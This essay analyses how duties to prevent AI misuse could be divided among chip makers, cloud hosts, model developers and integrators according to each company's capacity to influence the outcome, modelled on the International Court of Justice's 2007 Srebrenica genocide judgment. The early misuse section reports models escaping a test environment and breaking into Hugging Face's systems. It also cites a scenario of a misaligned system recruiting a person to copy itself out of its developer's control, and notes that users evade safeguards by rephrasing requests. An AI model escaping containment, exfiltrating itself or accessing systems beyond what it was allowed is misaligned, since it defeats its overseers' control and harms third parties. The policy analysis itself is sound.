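# Assigning duties to prevent AI misuse by each company's capacity to influence the outcome

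## AI misuse and the companies that could prevent it

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The person misusing a system seldom built it. Usually one company designed the chips, another owns the data centre, another trained the model and another put the model into a product, and any of them may be able to make misuse harder. How much each company should have to do to prevent misuse is an open question of law and policy. One possible answer comes from international law. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between States, held that a State's duty to prevent genocide grows with its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. A similar duty for the AI industry would require more from companies with more influence over the outcome.

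### What counts as misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from other AI harms partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user tells the system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, no one intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line, not knowing that it needs maintenance, and cause a power cut. The paper uses "misalignment" only for cases where a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend.

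A break-in in July 2026 shows why the distinction between misuse and other AI harms matters. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was not misuse, because no person had told the models to do it, though a criminal with the same tools might have done the same damage. Companies usually defend against misuse by checking who their customers are, refusing some of them and reporting others to the police, but these measures don't stop a model from escaping its own developer's test. Some cases could involve both kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. A duty to prevent misuse would cover the person's part and leave the rest to other rules.

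The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how criminals use AI to produce non-consensual intimate imagery and material for scams and blackmail. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use general-purpose models in their cyber operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

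There is no good count of AI misuse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) drew 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, but that figure also includes accidents and discrimination. They observe that the people affected by an incident bear the harm, while the organisations that provide or deploy the system are the ones able to prevent it.

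### From the chip to the user

The AI supply chain begins with chip makers, the very few companies that design or manufacture the processors used to train and run models. In *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), Curl and Rozenshtein estimate that NVIDIA has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of all advanced chips. The customers are mostly cloud companies and large AI developers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sale. Once sold, a chip belongs to the buyer, and the maker's later dealings with the buyer are mostly software support and the next order.

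A cloud host buys chips in bulk and rents out their computing capacity over a network. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest. They charge by use, so they already measure how many hours of processing each customer consumes. Because they keep the machines, they can also cut a customer off at once, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account.

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose models, often on a host's machines, and sell access to them, usually through a programming interface. The customer's software sends a request, the model processes it on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the software receives the answer. The developer therefore keeps running the model for as long as anybody uses it. Despite this continuing control, developers at first did little to scrutinize their customers.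 Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, reported that companies selling AI in this way typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended, and signed up smaller clients on standard-form contracts.

An integrator, which much of the literature calls a deployer, builds someone else's model into its own product or service. In August 2026, for instance, IBM was embedding OpenAI's models in the platform it uses to deliver consulting services. Integrators add their own instructions, settings and restrictions, and they deal with the user directly, through an account, a subscription or an employer's licence. The user often has no contract with anyone further upstream. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user also often sees little of what happens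 there.

Upstream companies in the AI supply chain are closer to the chips, and downstream companies are closer to the user. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations and found a network with loops rather than a single line. Counting only supply relationships, they place 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since private deals don't appear in public documents. A company can also hold several positions in the chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing capacity, trains models and offers them to the public in its Gemini application. ByteDance trains its own models but, according to one entry in the same data, also uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft. For this reason, Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to regulate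 companies by the function they perform more than by the kind of company they are.

Far fewer companies can prevent misuse of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. The developer cannot recall a released copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the model's safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where nobody monitors them. A user who runs such a model on a private machine, with no product built around it, needs neither a cloud host nor an integrator. The developer's influence mostly ends when it releases the model, and the chip maker's ends when it sells the chip. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability, and links powerful open-weight models to many misuse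 incidents.

### Many hands

Suppose a fraudster subscribes to an AI tool for writing advertisements and uses it to write messages that impersonate a bank. Four companies made the fraud easier, but none of them could see everything that happened. The company that sells the tool knows the subscriber's name, or at least the name on the payment card, but may never read the messages, and might mistake some of them for ordinary marketing if it did. The developer of the underlying AI model receives the requests, but they arrive under that company's account, mixed with those of its other customers. The cloud host can tell only that its servers are busy, and the chip maker knows nothing about the messages.

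Political theorists have long called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. By the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists had applied the idea to software, mainly to teams inside one organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI had changed the problem because the contributors were now separate companies, each of which kept control of its own component while selling it to the others as a service. They called the limit beyond which a company cannot see the rest of its supply chain the "accountability horizon". In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) warned that small firms dealing directly with customers may lack the power or access to address every risk in what they sell. Brown called for channels through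 which these firms could report problems up the chain to the supplier best able to fix them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same situation for AI agents that act on their own. According to the paper, developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not what customers will do with them. The firms between developers and users adapt the models without fully understanding those limits, and are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they will use the system for. Commercial confidentiality keeps each group from telling the others what it knows, and some risks appear only when the components are combined. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should bring the suppliers into the regulatory scheme and make them share far more information.

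Their analysis applies only partly to misuse. They write about banks and other regulated firms that want their AI systems to behave well, so passing more information down the chain to the user helps. In a case of misuse, the user is the wrongdoer, who knows most about the plan and has every reason to hide it. Telling that user how the safeguards work would make matters worse. Information about misuse therefore has to come from what the companies themselves notice, and they have to share it with each other.

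Even record-keepers disagree about who counts as a deployer of an AI system. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a public register, listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues instead follow European definitions, under which a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.

### Fault, role or influence

A lawmaker who wants to divide the work of preventing AI misuse needs a basis for giving duties to some companies and not others. The most familiar basis is fault. A fault rule places the burden on whoever caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care, and courts usually decide who that was afterwards. Most people would hold the user responsible first, and Curl and Rozenshtein accept that intentional misuse may be a reason to focus on users. But users may be anonymous or abroad, in which case lawmakers still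 have to decide which companies should have duties.

Courts have difficulty determining how much each party contributed to harm from AI misuse. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of one company that supplies the data, a second that trains the model, a third that adjusts it, a fourth that deploys it, and a user who does harm with the result. Proving each party's contribution often requires access to systems that the companies keep secret. The paper suggests a remedy from American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which every contributor owes its share unless it can show otherwise. This shifts the burden of proof to the contributors, but the court must still work out the shares.

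A rule based on formal role avoids the inquiry into each company's influence. The legislator defines the positions in the chain and attaches a list of duties to each, as the European Union's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. Companies can know their duties in advance. But a company's role may be a poor guide to its power. A two-person start-up and a multinational can both be integrators, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when the law separates responsibility from practical control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a record naming a downstream company as the owner of a finished system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

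The third possible ground for assigning duties is influence, meaning what a company could have done to prevent the harm, whatever its label. This resembles the least-cost avoider principle in accident law, which assigns liability to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein show that the choice of party can be contestable. In their example, an AI system gives false medical information, and the developer, the integrator, the platform that spread the answer and the user who believed it could each have prevented the harm at some cost. A duty based on influence can bind all of them at once, each to the extent of its power. Reed and colleagues propose something close to this, allocating responsibility by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", though contribution brings back some of the difficulties of fault.

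Basing duties on influence is difficult because a company cannot look up its influence in a statute, and that influence may change with every new product. A company may also prefer to have less influence, since that would reduce its duties. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself. Similarly, a company might design a service so that it cannot see what its customers do, then use that as a defence. Any duty based on influence needs to address this tactic.

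Assigning duties to companies by their capacity to influence the outcome also needs its own legal basis. The Court's 2007 judgment concerned the obligations of States under a treaty between States, so its test places no duty on any company. Applying the test to chip makers or model developers relies on an analogy, which may fail.

### Conduct, result and due diligence

Whatever the basis of its duty, a company must also know whether it has to prevent misuse or only make a proper effort to. Lawyers call the first an obligation of result and the second an obligation of conduct. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by noon has an obligation of result, so a late delivery is a breach even if the courier drove well. A doctor has an obligation of conduct, so a patient's death is not a breach if the treatment was competent.

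Due diligence is the care that can reasonably be expected of someone in the circumstances. For example, a school that takes children to the beach needs more adults than one that takes them to a museum, and even more if rough seas are forecast. No fixed number would be right for every trip, so a court or regulator has to judge case by case.

Existing regulation contains both sorts of obligation. According to Reed and colleagues, data protection law requires companies to achieve specified outcomes, while the rules for online platforms require care and skill in identifying and reducing risks. They find that the difference is smaller in practice, because regulators struggle to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure when the firm had sound systems. The duty to achieve an outcome therefore softens into what they, too, call due diligence, though they use the term in a narrower sense than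 the general one, to mean a standard somewhat stricter than reasonable care.

An obligation of conduct suits misuse better than an obligation of result, because the harm depends on another person's decision. Safeguards on models have improved, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users can still sometimes obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Under an obligation of result, a developer would be liable for every user who got past its safeguards, including those no reasonable precaution would have stopped. But a company may be able to meet an obligation of conduct with little more than paperwork. Reed and colleagues criticize the AI Act for this, because a regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests and filed its documents without learning whether the system became any safer. To be useful, the obligation must specify efforts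 that make a difference to the misuse in question, and those depend on what each company can see and stop.

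## The 2007 genocide judgment and its test of capacity to influence

The idea that a duty to prevent harm grows with influence comes from *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, a judgment that the International Court of Justice gave on 26 February 2007 in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia and Montenegro. Bosnia sued in March 1993, during the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. According to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007), this was the first time one country had sued another for breaching the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty in which States promise to prevent and punish genocide. Serbia and Montenegro were one State during the war, but Montenegro left in 2006, so the Court addressed its findings to Serbia alone.

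The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, but by twelve votes to three that it had violated its duty to prevent genocide at the town of Srebrenica in July 1995.

### Srebrenica and Serbia's links to the killers

Early in 1992, as Bosnia moved towards independence, Bosnian Serb politicians declared a separate republic, later called Republika Srpska. It never won international recognition as a State, but it held a large territory and had its own army. That army began with soldiers and equipment the Yugoslav army left behind when it withdrew from Bosnia in May 1992.

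Serbia generally denied supplying the Bosnian Serb army. General Sir Richard Dannatt, an expert witness for Bosnia, cited figures that the army's commander, General Ratko Mladić, gave in April 1995. Mladić said that 47 per cent of what his army needed came from the army of Serbia and Montenegro, and that 42.2 per cent of its infantry ammunition came from old Yugoslav stocks. The Court had no doubt that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial support, including money and the salaries of some of their officers.

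Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, was a Muslim enclave that the United Nations Security Council had declared a "safe area" in 1993. The Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July 1995, at first intending only to shrink the enclave to the town itself. It met little resistance, and around 9 July its leaders decided to take the town too. The town fell on 11 July. The soldiers sent women, children and old people away on buses, held back the men, and killed more than 7,000 of them, mostly between 13 and 16 July.

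The intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, distinguishes genocide from other mass killing. The Court found this intent proven only at Srebrenica, though it also found overwhelming evidence of massive killings elsewhere in Bosnia.

### Support without control

In international law, a State is responsible for its own conduct, which can include what other people do on its behalf. The massacres would have counted as Serbia's own acts if its army or another State body had carried them out, if the killers had depended on Serbia so completely that they were merely its instrument, or if the killers had acted on its instructions or under its effective control.

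Bosnia could not prove any of these. The Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with the government in Belgrade over strategy, which suggested to the Court that they had some real independence. To show effective control, Bosnia needed evidence that Serbia had directed the operation in which the killings took place, and general support for the Bosnian Serb army was not enough. The evidence indicated that some members of the army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

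Bosnia argued for a looser test, "overall control", which the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in 1999 in the trial of an individual. The Court rejected this test because it would make States responsible for acts too loosely connected with what their own officials had done. The Court first found a State directly responsible for committing genocide in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar, as Trapp reports in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026).

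The strict rule on control would have left Serbia with no responsibility for Srebrenica if the Convention had only forbidden States to commit genocide. The duty to prevent genocide also covers acts by people whom a State can influence but does not control. A State that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the killings themselves.

### Effort in proportion to influence

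Article I of the Convention contains the promise to prevent and to punish genocide. The Court held that prevention is a separate duty, not merely an introduction to the later articles, most of which concern punishment. This was partly because delegates drafting the text in 1948 had moved the promise from the preamble to Article I and struck out words that would have tied it to the later articles. The treaty contains very little detail on what the duty to prevent requires.

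The Court decided that the duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct, judged by a standard of due diligence. Each State must use all the means reasonably available to it. A State breaches the duty if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have helped prevent the genocide.

Serbia had not shown that it took any step to prevent the massacres, so the Court did not have to decide how much effort would have been enough. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how to judge a State that makes only a weak effort.

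What a State must do to prevent genocide depends first on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it or already committing it. This capacity varies greatly between States, depending among other things on their distance from the events and the strength of their political and other links with the main actors. The duty applies wherever the State is able to act, including outside its borders.

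The Court found that Serbia had a position of influence over the Bosnian Serbs unlike that of any other party to the Convention. It based this finding on their political, military and financial links, which had weakened since earlier in the war but were still very close. The Court did not discuss distance when it applied the test, and it gave no method for comparing the influence of a distant State with strong links to that of a neighbouring State with weak ones.

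Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had played down his influence. On 10 July 1995 he told a United Nations official not to expect much of him, saying the Bosnian Serbs did not listen to him. Four days later, at a meeting outside Belgrade, he told the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, that he did not control the matter. Yet Mladić came to the same meeting and, after Milošević intervened, appeared to agree in principle to Bildt's demands. The Court concluded that Serbia's claim to be powerless "hardly tallies" with its known influence.

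A State's capacity to influence events also depends on its legal position towards the people and the situation concerned, because it may act only within the limits of international law. A powerful army, for instance, does not by itself entitle a State to invade its neighbour, even if an invasion would stop a massacre. A State can ask the United Nations to act, but it must still take whatever lawful steps it can itself.

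Two orders the Court issued in 1993 had added to Serbia's legal duties. They required it to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide, and to ensure that the armed units it supported, and any people under its "control, direction or influence", did not commit the crime. In its 2007 judgment, the Court pointed to the word "influence" as a sign that the orders covered more than the people whose acts counted as Serbia's own. It identified no legal rule that would have stopped Serbia from putting pressure on Mladić.

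### A serious risk is enough

A State's duty to act begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. If it has means likely to deter the people it suspects, it must then use them as far as circumstances permit. A State cannot escape the duty by ignoring the evidence, because the duty also applies when it should have known of the risk.

According to the Court, Serbia's leaders knew how deep the hatred was between Serbs and Muslims in the region, and could hardly have been unaware of the risk once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. Bildt told Milošević in person on 14 July that he was concerned, and pressed him to get aid workers in and have the Red Cross register the prisoners. The Court also relied on the American general Wesley Clark's testimony at Milošević's trial. Clark said he had asked Milošević how he could have allowed the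 killings, and Milošević had answered that he warned Mladić, who did not listen. Milošević denied saying this.

If Clark's account is right, Milošević did warn Mladić. The Court treated the warning as evidence that Serbia knew of the danger, but gave it no credit as an attempt at prevention and concluded that Serbia's authorities "did nothing". A State with so much influence apparently needs to do more than object in private, although the Court did not say so explicitly.

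The dates show why the duty has to begin when there is a risk. The Bosnian Serbs decided to take the whole enclave between about 9 and 11 July, but the Court could not find an intent to commit genocide before about 12 or 13 July. Serbia's duty to act could therefore arise before the perpetrators had formed the plan. If the duty had begun only when Serbia had proof of a plan, Serbia would have had almost no time to act, since most of the killing was over within four days.

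### The excuse that nothing would have worked

The Court held that a State cannot defend itself by proving that the genocide would have happened even if it had done everything reasonably possible. This is partly because such a claim is generally hard to prove, but more importantly because several States, each doing its part, might together have prevented what one State could not.

For example, a militia preparing a massacre might get money from one State, fuel from another and weapons from a third. It could still carry out the massacre if it lost any one of these, but not if it lost all three. Each State could then truthfully say that cutting off its own supply would not have prevented the massacre. If that were a defence, all three could keep supplying the militia without breaching their duty, even though together they could have stopped the massacre. Under the Court's rule, none of them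 can use this defence.

Bosnia therefore only had to prove that Serbia had means of trying to stop the killings and "manifestly refrained from using them", not that it could have succeeded. Later in the judgment, the Court described the duty as falling on any State with the power to help restrain genocide "in any degree". Bastaki bases a broad reading of the test on these words in *The “Capacity to Influence”, State Responsibility, and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide*. The threshold is low, but the duty covers only measures that might have contributed to preventing genocide.

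The argument from combined efforts is the part of the judgment that bears most directly on AI misuse. A chip maker, a cloud host, a model developer and an integrator could each say that a determined criminal would have found another way, and sometimes each, taken alone, would be right. The Court's answer to States shows how to write a duty so that no company can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

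### No breach unless genocide follows

The duty to act begins when there is a serious risk of genocide, but in 2007 the Court held that a State breaches it only if genocide then takes place. It applied a general rule from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts statements of international law. Under that rule, a State breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. A State that ignored every warning would therefore escape responsibility if the perpetrators changed their minds or somebody else stopped them.

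Because the Court had found genocide only at Srebrenica, this rule meant that it did not examine whether Serbia should have done more to prevent atrocities in the rest of Bosnia. The rule has since come into question. According to *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026), the Court now recognises that a State may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide.

### Prevention and complicity

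Bosnia also accused Serbia of complicity in genocide, which the Convention lists as a separate wrong. The International Court of Justice rejected the accusation by eleven votes to four. The Court thought it especially important to explain why a State could fail to prevent genocide without being an accomplice to it.

An accomplice must give the perpetrators aid or assistance, for example by providing the means to commit the crime, whereas a State can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing. Serbia had certainly given aid, and the Court had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica used resources they had at least partly because of Serbia's general policy of support.

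But complicity also requires an accomplice to know, when it gives aid, that genocide is about to happen or is under way and that the perpetrators intend to destroy the group. The Court left open whether the accomplice must share that intent. The decision to kill the men of Srebrenica came shortly before the killing began, and Bosnia could not conclusively show that anyone had told Belgrade. For the duty to prevent, Bosnia needed to show only that Serbia knew, or should have known, of a serious danger, and the evidence of what Belgrade knew was enough for that.

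The standard of proof also differed slightly. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide and complicity. For the failure to prevent, Bosnia had less to prove, but the Court still required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

For suppliers of any kind, the difference in required knowledge matters most. A supplier rarely knows a particular customer's plans, but it may well know that some customers are dangerous. A rule against complicity therefore covers few of these suppliers, and a duty to prevent could cover many more.

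### Why Serbia paid nothing

Bosnia asked for full compensation. Under international law, a State that commits a wrong must undo the consequences as far as possible and pay for any damage it cannot undo, but only if the wrong caused that damage. The Court therefore had to ask whether the genocide would have happened even if Serbia had used every means it had. The Court had called this question irrelevant when deciding whether Serbia was in breach.

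Compensation required a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between Serbia's failure and the harm. The Court said this meant concluding, with enough certainty, that the genocide would have been averted had Serbia done its duty. Serbia had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serbs and should have used them, but nobody had shown that those means would have been enough. The Court therefore awarded no money. It formally declared that Serbia had violated the Convention, and considered this declaration appropriate satisfaction. It also rejected Bosnia's request for symbolic compensation for Serbia's failure to obey the 1993 orders.

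Breach and compensation thus follow different causal tests. A State is in breach if the measures it neglected might have contributed to prevention, but a victim can obtain compensation only by showing that those measures would have worked. The difference is defensible because the first test concerns the State's conduct and the second concerns the loss it caused. But it can leave victims with very little, especially where the argument from combined efforts is most useful. In the militia example, all three States would be in breach, yet none would have to pay compensation if a court asked whether each State's efforts alone would have averted the massacre.

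The Court had only one State before it and did not say how it would compensate victims when several States had failed together. A legislator who applied its test to companies would face this problem, since AI misuse usually involves several companies. Copying the Court's rule on compensation as well could mean that many companies breach the duty and none has to pay. Fines for the breach itself or a rule for sharing the cost of the harm would avoid this, but neither comes from the judgment.

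### A ruling about one treaty

The Court said that it did not purport to "establish a general jurisprudence" for all treaty duties to prevent particular acts. It noted that many other treaties impose such duties, including those against torture, terrorist bombings, and attacks on diplomats and United Nations staff. What each treaty requires depends on its wording and on the acts it aims to prevent. The Court also declined to decide whether States have a general duty, apart from particular treaties, to stop others from violating basic norms of international law.

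So even a State's duty to prevent terrorist bombings need not have the same content as its duty to prevent genocide. Extending the duty to AI companies by analogy is a much larger step, because both the harm and the kind of actor that has to prevent it are different. Moreover, Serbia had its duty because it was party to a treaty in which States promise to prevent genocide, and its influence determined only how much that promise required.

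## How later rulings and scholars have treated the test

In the Bosnian case, Bosnia and Serbia both assumed that a State's duty to prevent genocide abroad depended on how much control it had over foreign territory, and neither argued for a test based on influence. The traditional idea of jurisdiction ties a State's duties to the places and people under its authority. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, objected that the Court had given up this idea for a "much vaguer" one.

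### Is influence too vague?

Judge Leonid Skotnikov voted against the Court's finding that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. He complained that the Court "came up with an initiative" that neither side had requested, and he thought its aim commendable but political. Gattini thinks this criticism may go too far, but he too has the impression that the judges tailored most of their arguments to this case.

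He finds the part about a State's legal position especially obscure. He thinks the Court more likely wanted to stress the legal limits on what a State may do than to say that a State owes more on its own territory and for its own officials, because distance and political links already cover that. Those limits raise the question of whether a State may use force without United Nations approval to stop a genocide, which the judges did not want to discuss.

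A territorial test would be easier to apply, but it would divide States into those with a duty and those with none. Serbia helped pay and supply the Bosnian Serb army. A territorial test might still have freed it from any duty if it did not also control the ground around Srebrenica, however much pressure it could have put on the army's commander. Basing each State's duty on its actual position avoids that result.

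The test's drawback is uncertainty, which is also a drawback of ordinary negligence law. But national courts have decided thousands of negligence cases, and people can learn from them what the standard requires. The International Court of Justice has decided very few cases on preventing genocide. A State with moderate influence cannot tell from the 2007 judgment whether it should send an envoy, cut off aid or impose sanctions.

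### Distant States

In 1993 Bosnia seriously considered suing other States, including the United Kingdom, for failing to prevent genocide. Serbia's lawyer Ian Brownlie later warned the Court that applying the Convention abroad without limit would make it "chaotic and extra-legal". The 2007 judgment set no geographical limit, so lawyers still disagree about whether the duty binds every State or only those with special links to the perpetrators.

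Part of the judgment favours the narrower reading. The Court stressed how unusual Serbia's influence was and relied on its two 1993 orders. Gattini notes that the judges felt they needed these orders, which put Serbia under a stricter duty than other States. If so, the case is weaker evidence that influence alone is enough.

The broader reading relies on the words "in any degree", which Bastaki emphasises. Mark Kersten takes a similar view in *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026). He writes that the Convention obliges all States to prevent genocide once there is a serious risk of it, and that many States failed to act over Gaza, where he thinks the risk has been obvious for years. He does not discuss how much each State should have done.

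The two readings differ less than they seem to, because a duty can bind every State while requiring little of most of them. The Convention names only a few preventive steps. A State can call on the United Nations to act, and it must pass laws that punish genocide, which may deter some perpetrators. Even a small and distant State can do both. The disagreement matters mainly for a distant State that stays silent, since only the broader reading would put it in breach.

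A State can also gain influence from a task it has accepted. Dutch peacekeepers were guarding Srebrenica for the United Nations when it fell. Gattini thinks they too had a strengthened duty to prevent genocide, and remarks that they "did not do much". They had no political links with the Bosnian Serbs, but they were in the enclave and had the job of protecting it.

### How specific the danger must be

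Gattini also questions whether Serbia knew enough to be under a duty before the killing began. He accepts that its leaders must have been aware of a risk of massacres as the town fell. But he doubts that a long history of hatred amounts to a real and present danger of genocide, especially as the Court found no genocidal plan before about 12 July. In his view, Serbia's conduct after the genocide started matters most. A State can hardly prevent something that is already happening, and Gattini resolves this difficulty by treating the failure to prevent as a continuing breach that grows worse as the killing goes on.

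Some evidence he cites points the other way. David Owen, an international mediator during the war, told the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that Milošević had helped to dissuade Mladić from taking Srebrenica in 1993. Milošević feared a bloodbath if Bosnian Serb troops entered the town, because of the hostility between the two armies. He therefore knew of a specific danger at Srebrenica and had already influenced Mladić over it.

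However, a bloodbath is not necessarily genocide, so the testimony does not settle how closely the danger a State foresees must match the crime that follows. The same problem would arise with AI misuse, because a company may know that its product appeals to criminals without knowing whether they will use it for fraud, blackmail or something worse. If the law required the company to foresee the exact crime, its duty would seldom begin early enough for it to prevent the crime.

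### Why only clear failures count

The Court never explained what Serbia should have done. Gattini suggests Serbia could have cut financial ties or imposed sanctions, but both take time, and most of the killing was over in four days. He doubts that firmer conduct by Belgrade, short of military intervention, would have made the catastrophe much smaller.

The judges also disagreed about whether Serbia had a chance to prevent the massacres. Shi Jiuyong and Abdul Koroma pointed to a Security Council resolution of 12 July 1995 that demanded the withdrawal of the Bosnian Serb forces. They called it a "moment of opportunity" that Serbia had missed. Peter Tomka concluded from the Yugoslav tribunal's findings that Serbia could not have prevented the massacres.

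Doing nothing is a manifest failure, so the Court could leave these questions open. Setting the threshold that high makes sense because a government facing a possible genocide has to choose quickly between threats, sanctions and private talks, while judges rule years later, knowing how the choice turned out. If every poor choice were a breach, an obligation of conduct would come close to an obligation of result.

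Under the manifest failure threshold, a State might escape responsibility with a token effort. A lawmaker could reduce this risk for companies by setting a lower threshold. This would be fairer to companies than to States, because a regulator can tell companies in advance which measures it expects.

### States that supply weapons

A State that arms people who go on to commit genocide may be their accomplice, or may have failed to prevent the crime. The Court required less knowledge for a failure to prevent than for complicity, and Gattini is not convinced that it should have. He points out that in national criminal law a failure to act can also be complicity, and that courts generally require more to hold someone liable for a failure to act than for an act. He finds it almost impossible to understand, without the Court's fine distinctions about knowledge and proof, why the same evidence was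 too weak for complicity but strong enough for a failure to prevent.

His comparison with criminal law has limits because a criminal court punishes people, whereas the finding against Serbia led to a declaration and no payment. A less serious finding can reasonably require less knowledge.

*Nicaragua v. Germany* is the case closest to that of a company supplying a tool. Nicaragua sued on 1 March 2024 over Germany's support for Israel during the war in Gaza. It argued, among other things, that Germany was failing to prevent genocide while exporting arms to Israel, and asked for an emergency order to stop military aid. On 30 April 2024 the Court refused by fifteen votes to one.

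The judges relied largely on Germany's account of its exports. German companies need a government licence to export weapons. Germany said that the value of licences for Israel had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. It also said that since the fighting began it had granted only four licences for what German law classes as war weapons. Three were for training or testing material, and the fourth was for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons.

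The Court left the merits for a later judgment, so it did not find the exports lawful. It rejected Germany's request to dismiss the case and repeated its 2007 holding on the duty to prevent genocide. It also reminded all States of their duties when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict, because the recipients might use the arms to violate the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. The two States' main written arguments were due in July 2025 and July 2026.

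Germany's licensing system and falling exports helped it at the emergency stage. A duty on companies could likewise count checks made before a sale in a company's favor. But the value of a supplier's sales is a poor measure of its influence. A State that exports a few parts nobody else makes may have more influence over the buyer than one that exports a great deal of ordinary ammunition.

### The ruling against Myanmar

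On 19 November 2026 the Court decided The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in northern Rakhine State. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026), the judges found that Myanmar's security forces had killed at least 10,000 civilians during what the army called clearance operations. They held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide.

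The International Court of Justice devoted 164 paragraphs to whether Myanmar had itself committed genocide and 18 to its duty to prevent it. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, the Court found that the State had also failed to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside its security forces. Soldiers and Buddhist villagers acted together in 2017, when they killed ten Rohingya men at the village of Inn Din.

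In Myanmar's case, the Court held the State responsible for committing genocide and, separately, for failing to stop other people who took part. The two findings complement each other, whereas Bosnia's lawyers had argued that a State's failure to prevent genocide hardly matters once the State has committed it. But the other people in Myanmar's case were on its own soil and fought beside its own army. Few States will ever have more influence over perpetrators than that, so the second finding does not settle what a distant State must do to prevent genocide.

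Serbia paid nothing, whereas the Court ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya and let those it had displaced return home. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done and how much it should pay, and the amount will be settled in a later phase of the case. Since Myanmar committed genocide itself, the order does not show that a State that only failed to prevent genocide would have to pay.

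Gattini thinks the Court could have been more generous in 2007 about the suffering of the victims' families, though he adds that Bosnia had not asked for money for the failure to prevent itself. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands considered about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had allowed to leave their compound near Srebrenica. It put the men's chance of survival, had they been able to stay, at 10 per cent, and so held the Dutch State liable for 10 per cent of their families' losses. The ruling applied Dutch law on a State's liability to individuals, not the influence test, but it offers lawmakers a way to award compensation when nobody can prove that one more precaution would have prevented the harm.

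### Breach before any harm

In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court applied its 2007 rule that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The judges found that both sides had committed acts of the kind the Convention lists, but without the intent to destroy a group. Because there had been no genocide, the Court rejected the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent one, without having to consider how serious the risk had been or what Serbia had done about it.

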